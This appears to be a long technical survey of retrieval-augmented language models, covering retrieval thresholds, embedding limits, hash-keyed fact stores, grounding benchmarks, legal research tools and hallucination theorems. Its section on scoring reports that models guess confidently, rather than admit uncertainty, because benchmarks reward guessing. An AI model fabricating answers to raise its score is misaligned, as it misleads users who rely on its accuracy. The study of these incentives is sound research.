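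False acceptances also become more likely as a store grows. Suppose a question has no answer in the store, and each entry has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above τ anyway. If these chances are independent, at least one of n entries will pass with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ.

This is about 21% for the 240 million entries that Co-LMLM drew from Wikipedia, and about 89% for the 2.2 billion entries in a larger version of its store. Real entries aren't independent, but a threshold that works for a small store may still be too low for a large one.

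Zahn and colleagues tried a fixed similarity threshold of 0.75 and found that it rejected correct matches as their store filled up. They attribute this to crowding, but adding entries can't change the similarity between a question and its own entry. The wording of the questions seems a more likely cause. Zahn and colleagues replaced the threshold with a small classifier that uses features such as question words and proper nouns to separate factual questions from requests such as "Write a poem about Paris". The best version was right 97.8% of the time, but it only determines whether to search the store, not whether the store has an answer.

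A trained gate, like the one that determines whether to copy a stored answer in Mixture-of-Memories, can use more evidence than a single similarity score. It still needs a cutoff, and it can make the same two errors.

### Where Co-LMLM's lookups go wrong

Feldman and colleagues classified the errors made by Co-LMLM, the Cornell model that searches its store with its own hidden state, on a random sample of 100 PopQA questions. The version they examined, trained on web text, answered 55 correctly. Of the 45 errors, 32 were wrong retrievals, in which the model made a lookup at the right point but no returned entry contained the answer. Another 12 were missing retrievals, in which the model never looked up the fact it was asked for. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the right answer but didn't use it.

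One wrong retrieval came from the question "Who was the director of *The Photo*?" The correct answer was Hossein Shahabi, but the lookup returned Philip Tannura, a cinematographer. The model then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published monthly in Québec from June 1952. It assembled this description from four more lookups. Each returned exact text from the store, but nothing ensured that the four texts were about the same magazine.

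In one case of missing retrieval, when asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter.

Another question was "Who is the author of *Rage*?" The model retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title, but the test counted this as wrong because its reference answer was Jonathan Kellerman. The store may have worked perfectly here. At least five books are called *Rage*, and the question doesn't specify which one, so no storage format can remove the ambiguity. A system could list all the authors or ask the user which book they mean, but only if it detects that there are several.

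The researchers couldn't always confirm that the store held the right fact, so some of the 32 wrong retrievals may be cases where the system should have reported that it had no entry. The sample is also small and covers one model with 360 million parameters.

Forcing a lookup before every answer fixed 6 of the 12 missing retrievals in the sample. On all 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong, a net gain of 38 answers, or 2.7 percentage points. When no key reached Co-LMLM's usual threshold, the model still answered without a retrieved fact.

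The form of the query also makes a large difference. Feldman and colleagues used the same annotated text to train a variant that writes each query as a question in words, which a separate embedding model turns into a vector. The variant scored 43.2% on PopQA and 15.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 50.6% and 36.9% for Co-LMLM.

### Are the vectors too small?

Retrieval may return the wrong fact because a vector of fixed size can't distinguish enough entries. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind for questions with several right answers. They considered a store of n documents where, for every set of k documents, some query must return exactly that set. Each document in the set must also score at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. All vectors have length one and d dimensions.

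Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart. So if we draw a ball of radius γ around every query, the balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With a billion documents and γ = 0.1, returning every set of 1,000 requires at least 6,177 dimensions, while the largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096. Returning every pair requires at least 17. For a single document, the formula gives only 9, so it hardly restricts the lookup of one fact.

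Weller and colleagues also built a test named LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what different people like. It has 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches words, scored almost perfectly. But when the researchers replaced the items in a smaller set of documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, a leading embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

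Vector size doesn't explain these failures. The embedding models had up to 4,096 dimensions, but 12 were enough when the researchers fitted the vectors directly to the answers for that smaller set.

In theory, a single fact needs very few dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, define a perfect threshold as one for which

q·k ≥ τ + m if the entry is relevant, and q·k ≤ τ − m if it isn't.

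The margin m is the room for error on either side of the threshold. If this margin held for every question, all entries would score below the threshold when none was relevant, and the system could reliably report that it has no matching fact. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for questions with k relevant entries, so three are enough for a single fact.

However, the margin can be tiny. If a million keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each question has the same vector as its key, the right key scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score about 0.99999999998, so a very small error in the question's vector can select the wrong entry. Bangachev and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for nearly the largest possible margin. This number grows very slowly with the size of the store, and they conclude that dimension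 isn't the main barrier.

### Turning the question into a vector

Even if suitable vectors exist, a model must still produce them from the words of a question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured this step separately, using 20 collections of documents and questions and keeping the document vectors fixed. For each question, they used the known answers to search for a vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all the collections, the best vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The vectors that trained models produced from the questions rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often retrieved less than 25%.

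The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because, if a question has one right document and all document vectors have the same length, that document's own vector always works as a query. Still, the result shows that most of the loss comes from how the model turns the question into a vector, not from the document vectors being too close together.

More training on similar questions didn't solve the problem. After training on part of LIMIT, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered every training question correctly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. Every document it needed had appeared in the training questions, so it had memorized those questions without learning how to match new ones to documents.

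Wikum and colleagues also proved that learning to form queries can be hard in principle. In their task, a small network could form perfect queries, but the right document depends on whether certain pairs of keywords contain an odd or even number of words from the question, so changing one word can lead to a completely different document. A learner that can use only averages over the training data would need exponentially many of them to do better than chance, while one that can examine individual examples solves the task quickly. They acknowledge that the task is contrived. The proof shows that such a barrier can exist, but not that it caused the failures in their tests.

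A partial remedy is to store several vectors for each text, often one per token, so that a search can match different parts of a question separately. On LIMIT, a model of this kind retrieved 99.8% of the right documents for new questions after the same training. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some ranking tasks, single vectors must be exponentially large, while several vectors per text need only grow polynomially. Using several vectors can improve the ranking, but the search always has a highest-ranked result, so it still needs a threshold to report that a fact is missing.

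### Knowledge Objects

Exact addressing avoids similarity scores altogether. Zahn and colleagues propose storing each fact as a Knowledge Object, a triple such as (France, capital, Paris). Its address is

hash(subject, relation).

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) uses the hash function SHA-256, which has so many possible outputs that two different keys practically never share an address. In Zahn and Chana's follow-up system, a small language model extracts the subject and relation from the user's question. The system hashes them and returns either the entry at that address or a "not found" signal. A larger model then writes the answer.

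Zahn and colleagues tested the original design on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia. Lookup by hash always returned the right fact. A similarity search, used for questions in ordinary language, ranked the right fact first 45.7% of the time and in the top five 77.6% of the time. It did better with fewer facts, at 98% for 100 and 88% for 1,000.

The table combines results from both papers, in percent. The first three rows show how often the right entry came first. The last row shows how often a language model answered correctly after the similarity search gave it five entries.

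| Stored facts | Similarity search | Exact keys |
|---|---|---|
| 16,309 facts from Wikipedia | 45.7 | 100 |
| 10,000 measurements of wines | 28.0 | 100 |
| 40 nearly identical documents | 20.0 | 100 |
| 10,000 invented facts about drugs | 100 | 100 |

Similarity search can be reliable for some collections, but it works poorly when entries differ only in a number or a code. The wine facts differ only in details such as a sample number, as in "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210", so their vectors are almost the same. The invented drug facts contain more distinctive names and codes, and ordinary text retrieval was as accurate as exact keys for them. All these searches used one small embedding model with 384 dimensions, so a stronger one might do better on the Wikipedia facts.

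Zahn and Chana therefore suggest using exact keys only when needed. Their system measures the average similarity among the top search results. If it is above 0.85, the system moves results that share keys with the question up the ranking. In their tests, this reranking fixed the search among nearly identical documents and never triggered on a standard collection of scientific texts.

### How far the argument for hashing goes

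Zahn and colleagues conclude from these results, and from the interference between similar keys in a matrix memory, that reliable memory needs separate addresses. When they tested a matrix memory whose keys had an average similarity of about 0.7, accuracy fell to 40% with five facts and to 5% with 20. They write that no increase in model capacity or training data can overcome this.

The limit they derive applies only to facts that a system writes into shared weights while in use, adding each one to whatever is already there. The researchers state that it doesn't apply to facts learned in pretraining, when repeated passes over the data can adjust keys and values together. So it doesn't show that an ordinary language model can't recall its facts reliably. Even for facts written during use, better rules cause less interference than the simple one their matrix uses to add facts.

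The follow-up paper adds a test of Titans, a neural memory that stores new facts by updating its weights as it reads. Titans learned every fact in training but completed the facts correctly only 0% to 40% of the time. It scored 45% to 85% on multiple-choice questions, so it had kept some information that it couldn't produce in the completion test. This is good evidence that storing a fact and retrieving it are separate problems. But the test covered only 10 to 50 facts and used a small version of Titans with 128-dimensional vectors, so it is weak evidence about larger memories.

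In the follow-up, Zahn and Chana also put up to 7,000 facts directly into the input of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contrary to their expectations, it answered between 97% and 100% of the questions correctly. It also made no errors on 1,000 facts chosen to be easily confused, with similarities above 0.95. Attention can read each fact in the input separately, so similar facts don't have to blend as they do in a single matrix. A hash table is not the only way to tell similar facts apart, but the input has limited space and the model must process it again for each question.

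### Getting from the question to the key

The scores on Wikipedia facts, 45.7% for similarity search and 100% for hash lookup, don't fairly compare two ways of storing facts, because both methods read the same separate entries. The similarity search started from a question in ordinary language, whereas the hash lookup was given the correct subject and relation and so skipped the step where the search made its errors.

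Suppose a store records Kellerman as the author of the novel *Rage* under the key (Rage, author). If the language model turns the question "Who wrote *Rage*?" into (Rage, written by), the hash is completely different and the system reports "not found", even though the fact is there. A list of synonyms could fix this, but it wouldn't help when two books share a title. If someone adds Woodward's *Rage* under the same key, Woodward overwrites Kellerman. The store could give each book its own identifier, but the system would then have to work out which book the user means. If it chooses the wrong one, the lookup finds an exact match and returns the wrong author, with no low similarity score to indicate a mistake.

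In Zahn and Chana's tests, a small language model extracted the right key from every clear question, even when the surrounding text was long or informal. It succeeded only 80% of the time when the wording was unusual, such as "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" instead of "Ki for EGFR inhibition". The complete system therefore made errors on these questions, although the hash table itself made none.

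The same mismatch can occur when a system writes a fact. Zahn and colleagues asked language models to turn ten sentences into entries without giving them a fixed list of relations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the expected relation name 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 60% of the time. One model wrote "was_born_in" where the test expected "birth_place". If a user later queried "birth_place", the system would report that the fact is missing. A fixed list of relations prevents this, but someone has to draw it up in advance and decide which relation each sentence expresses.

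Someone also has to decide how much detail a key should include. Among the nearly identical documents, three trials report different strengths for the same drug's effect on the same protein. If the key contained only the drug and the type of measurement, all three results would share one address. The key would also need the year or phase of the trial, and a question that mentions neither would still be ambiguous. Zahn and colleagues limit their 100% result to relations with exactly one value per subject, such as a country's capital. Relations that can have several values, such as a country's neighbours, would need a list.

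"Not found" therefore means only that the store has no entry under the key the system computed. That is still more informative than the nearest entry, and the system can respond by declining to answer or asking the user for more detail. Zahn and colleagues also suggest trying the hash first and falling back on similarity search. This would recover many facts that users ask about in unexpected words. But for a fact that isn't in the store, the fallback would return the closest entry, and the system would again need a threshold to reject it.

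## Does the answer stay faithful to the fact retrieved?

Even when a lookup returns the right entry, a language model usually has to turn it into an answer, and its weights may hold a different version of the same fact. The answer can then go wrong in four ways:

- The model answers from its weights and ignores the passage. The passage reports that Beats Music now belongs to Sony, and the model answers "Apple".
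- The model repeats a false passage. The passage places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, and the model answers "Cape Town".
- The model adds a detail that the passage doesn't contain. The passage states only that Apple owns Beats Music, and the answer includes a purchase price.
- The model combines true statements into a false one. The passage mentions that Bob's mother was born in New York, and the model answers that Bob was born there.

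An answer that repeats a false passage is still faithful to it, so training a model to rely more on its passages should also make it repeat their mistakes more often. A correct update and a false report are the same kind of input to the model, since both are text that contradicts its weights.

### When the passage contradicts the weights

Researchers study such conflicts by giving a model passages that disagree with what it learned in training. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers either replaced a name in a true passage or had a language model write a passage supporting a wrong name. In the more recent KARLA tests, a model given altered triples in its input usually gave the altered answer, but did so less often for the most popular subjects, about which it had probably learned the most.

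It is hard to know how firmly a model has memorized a real fact. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) therefore invented 1,600 facts, each pairing an identifier, such as E000000, with a five-digit code. They added LoRA matrices to Qwen2.5-3B and trained them until the model could recite the codes. They then put codes in the prompt and recorded whether the model answered from the prompt or from memory.

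The outcome depended on how Liang and colleagues had taught the model the codes. After training with a single question format, the model could recite a code only in that format, and it never answered with the memorized code when the prompt contained a different one. After training with 53 formats, paraphrases and distracting text, it could recite every code, however they worded the question. But its success rate at reading a code from the prompt fell to 0%, a failure they call "context deafness".

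It occurred when they trained the feed-forward layers, either alone or with the attention weights. When they trained only the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to, the model still read 95% of codes from the prompt but recited only 12% from memory.

When firmly memorized codes conflicted with the prompt, the first digit of the model's answer matched the memorized code about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit the match rate was close to chance. The model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread probability over the digits, did not rise, even though it was producing wrong codes and the right ones were in its weights.

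Liang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the lasting effects of training from the temporary effects of the prompt. Each layer changes the hidden state from h to h + Δ(h). Training shapes these changes so that different questions about a known fact lead to nearly the same state. The prompt acts through attention and influences the state only while its tokens are in the input.

To check which parts of the original model could produce the pulls, they computed the Jacobian J for each part of a layer. This matrix describes how a small change in the input alters the output. They split it into

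J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

S stretches or shrinks the state, and A rotates it. The squared size of S was about 25 times larger in the feed-forward part than in the attention parts. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers create the pulls. A large S means that these layers change the state strongly, but it doesn't show that the changes store facts.

A model can contradict a retrieved passage because its weights also affect the scores of possible answers. Suppose the passage adds 3 to the score of "Sony" and the weights add 4 to the score of "Apple". The model then answers "Apple". An instruction to use only the passage may raise the 3, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will exceed the 4.

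The experiment shows that context deafness can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. The training data for the codes contained no examples in which the model had to read the answer from the prompt, so losing this ability is unsurprising. Developers of commercial models, by contrast, train them to use supplied documents.

### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what a 404 error means is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

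Joren and colleagues, most of them at Google, call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer, but a false passage can pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of sufficiency matched human judgments on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

They then compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved text. The figures are percentages of questions.

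| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the retrieved text lets a model answer questions it otherwise couldn't. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passage and 66.1% with an insufficient one. Part of that rise may come from harder questions, since passages are more likely to be insufficient for them.

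The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model supplied a missing fact from its weights. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages stated that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse but not that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series, so the answer, though useful, was not fully faithful to the passages.

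A system that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

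These are 2024 models, and many newer systems search repeatedly. In an example from Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, one document gives only a server's ID, and the system uses that ID to search another database for the server's specifications. But Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) found in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer inputs also contain more irrelevant information, which makes answers worse.

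### Legal research tools

Sellers of legal research software made some of the strongest claims for retrieval. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for blocking the sunlight to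 a solar panel.

People graded every answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A separate grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, hallucinated on just over one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A tool can lower its overall hallucination rate by answering fewer questions, even if the answers it gives are no more reliable.

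GPT-4, which had no access to documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have helped. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have increased its errors and made retrieval look more helpful than it was.

Many of the errors involved real documents. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case about it without mentioning that the court had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool credited a court with a policy that the defendant had announced. It also described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Magesh and colleagues argue that errors with genuine citations may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

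The rates cover whole systems, so they include errors caused by retrieving the wrong documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. No search could have found an opinion by Wilgarten, so the tool should have replied that it found no such judge.

The tests ran between March and May 2024, so their results contradict the companies' claims at the time but don't measure their current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason and notes that the flaws seem to be in older versions.

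### Current benchmarks

A more direct test gives the model a document and checks whether the answer uses only information from that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, FACTS Grounding. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the answers. An answer fails if it makes even one informative claim that the document doesn't support, or if it doesn't properly address the request.

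The table compares these scores with scores on FACTS Parametric, a benchmark of factual questions that a model must answer from its weights. All scores are percentages from December 2025.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

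Some newer models were less faithful than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro had much more factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 5 points lower on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Developers have since released several newer models, which may score higher.

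The judges also make mistakes, so these scores don't mean that the best models add unsupported claims to a quarter of their answers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published figures imply that the human raters found 252 answers supported and 68 unsupported. Gemini wrongly rejected 42 of the supported answers and accepted 35 of the unsupported ones, while GPT-5 wrongly rejected 69 and accepted 22. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model did.

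If the judges make errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose every answer was supported would score only about 78%. The leading scores are already close to that. The benchmark can still distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it can't show how many unsupported claims the best ones still make.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models' summaries contain information missing from the original text. The leaderboard recently moved to a larger and harder set of documents. *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post, gives hallucination rates on this set of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026 and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test covers only summaries, so these rates may not apply when a model answers questions from retrieved text.

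### Detecting unsupported text

A separate model can check an answer against the document before the user sees it. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built a 4-billion-parameter model that takes a document and a claim, classifies whether the document supports the claim, and writes a justification. They trained it on about 75,000 synthetic examples, with a large model's outputs as the good examples and a small model's as the bad ones.

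Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on supported and unsupported claims, and guessing would score 50%. By this measure, HalluGuard scored 84.0% on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved text, and averaged 75.7% across 11 datasets. The model it was built on scored 83.7% and 73.8%, so the special training added little on RAGTruth. On ExpertQA, which contains specialist questions, HalluGuard scored 60.0%, and no other model in the comparison exceeded 60.9%.

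Suppose a detector correctly classifies 84% of supported claims and 84% of unsupported claims, and a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The detector flags 42 of the 50 unsupported claims, but also 152 of the 950 supported ones. Deleting every flagged claim reduces the share of unsupported claims from 5% to about 1%, but also removes 16% of the supported claims.

HalluGuard compares claims only with the document, so it will approve an accurate copy of a false passage. It should also reject a true answer that comes from the model's weights, because the document doesn't support it.

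Other detectors look inside a network. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, had one model read a source text followed by a sentence that might not agree with it. They took the model's hidden state h at the sentence's final full stop and estimated the probability that the sentence was unsupported as

σ(w·h + b),

where w and b come from training on labelled examples and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The method needs only one pass through the text and works even if another model wrote the sentence.

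On news articles, the detector's F1 was 0.97 to 0.99. But GPT-4.1 had written the false sentences on request by inserting invented details, and natural errors may be harder to spot. The detector did worse on stories that ended with a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, where the best F1 was 0.84, with a 27-billion-parameter model. If half the endings were contradictions, as the paired design suggests, labelling every ending as unsupported would give an F1 of 0.67. The detector may also struggle with wrongly combined facts for the same reason, since each detail in the answer also appears in the source.

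O'Neill and colleagues also report that changing a model's hidden states along the direction w made it hallucinate more or less often. The direction therefore seems to affect what the model writes, not just reflect it.

Liang and colleagues found a related signal when they asked the model about identifiers that weren't in the training data. The original model declined to answer, but with the added matrices it invented five-digit codes, often with high confidence. Its hidden state was farther from the states for memorized codes when it invented an answer than when it recalled one. This distance distinguished invented answers from recalled ones without rejecting any correct answers, which the output probabilities could not do. They report a similar separation for ordinary factual questions in the original model.

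The measure requires a reference set of hidden states for facts the model knows, which is easy to collect for 1,600 invented codes but not for all the facts stored in a language model's weights. It also tests whether the model has memorized an answer, not whether the answer agrees with a passage.

### Low error rates and guarantees

Better models have become better at staying within a document, but not steadily. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1 on FACTS Grounding, and its successor GPT-5.1 then lost most of that gain. The errors that remain may also become harder to notice. Liang and colleagues estimate the share of invented answers given with maximum confidence as

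C = exp(−c/Δ),

where c is a constant and Δ is the average gap between the scores at the model's output. They found that Δ grows with model size, which pushes C towards 1. So a larger model may make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will look like confident, correct answers.

The error rate also depends on whether a test counts claims or whole answers. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported and the claims are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. This may partly explain Westlaw's high rate in the legal study, where its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

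A system can get a perfect test score and still make errors. One that gets one answer in 100 wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random test questions without a mistake. The score also applies only to questions similar to those in the test. Users may ask about subjects on which the model is more likely to answer from its weights instead of the passage, and someone may write a passage to mislead the model.

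A guarantee of faithfulness would have to rule out unfaithful answers for every question and passage, including untested ones. Copying a value directly from the store can provide this guarantee, but when a model writes the answer itself, an unsupported token can still receive the highest score.

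## What can be proved about fabrication?

Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems about when language models must make errors. Each theorem rests on assumptions that don't hold for every system, particularly one that may refuse to answer. The theorems therefore don't prove that fabrication is unavoidable in every system, although the papers' titles suggest it.

### Facts that appear only once

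Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked whether a model would still invent facts if its training data contained no errors. They considered arbitrary facts, such as what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, so if the training data doesn't contain it, no rule reveals whether it is true. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523.

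The simplest version of their proof needs four assumptions:

- The training data is a random sample of n documents, each with at most one arbitrary fact, and all these facts are true.
- False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and equally common on average.
- The model is calibrated, which means that statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability on average.

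The missing mass is the share of future text made up of true facts that don't appear in the training sample. A calibrated model must assign at least about this much total probability to unseen statements. The sample doesn't show which of these statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

The missing mass can't be observed directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample, using the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. If you remove a document at random, the others lack its fact only when that fact appeared once. This share therefore estimates how often the next document will contain a new fact.

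Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / false statements) − 7/√n.

They also described a calibrated model that mostly repeats facts from training and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its fabrication rate is no higher than the share of one-off facts, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models.

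The theorem doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published books. Models do invent book titles, but Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited capacity. They also caution that the result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption that unseen statements are equally common, the error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero.

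### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They compared generating text with the task of judging whether a response is valid. In their imagined test, half the examples are valid responses from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a response as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For a single question, they proved that

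generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid responses. δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to responses above the cut-off and their total probability in real text.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make:

- It accepts a false response. The model then generates that response with a probability above 1/E, but the response makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
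- It rejects valid responses. Real text then puts some probability below the cut-off, and a model with a small δ must put about as much there. The valid responses below the cut-off can absorb at most V/E of it, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to false responses.

Training on text tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions, and a flexible model would learn to do that.

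For arbitrary facts, no classifier can do better than chance on questions that the training data never answers. From this, Kalai and colleagues derived a second bound, which also holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the data. Suppose the data contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so 2/E is 0.0055, and the next term is 0.0050. A calibrated model must therefore give a wrong date at least 18.9% of the time when the questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues also constructed a calibrated model that would be wrong no more than about 20.0% of the time, so the bound is close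 to the best possible.

With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. The 2023 formula gives no information about birthdays, because its third term is 300/364, or 82%.

Suppose a system looks up birthdays in a database of every birthday in the training data, and replies "I don't know" about anyone else. This system never gives a wrong date, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because it refuses in the 20% of cases where real text would state a date, so δ is 0.20. The theorem implies errors only for a model that states facts as often as real text does.

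Kalai and colleagues likewise write that "a non-hallucinating model could be easily created" from a database and a calculator. The model would answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, do arithmetic, and otherwise output "I don't know". In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

### Tests that reward guessing

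Developers usually train a base model further, which can teach it to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how developers score them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right, even a random birthday, has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The same incentive applies to a model with a search tool when the search finds nothing useful.

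They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, so guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

In April 2026, *Nature* published a new version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once on its own and once with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The figures are percentages of questions.

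| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

On the plain questions, a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini rarely declined to answer and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. But even when GPT-5-mini was free to decline, 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

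### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a result that doesn't depend on calibration. It assumes a ground truth f that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible string of text. A model hallucinates if, however many examples of f it trains on, its output still differs from f's for at least one string.

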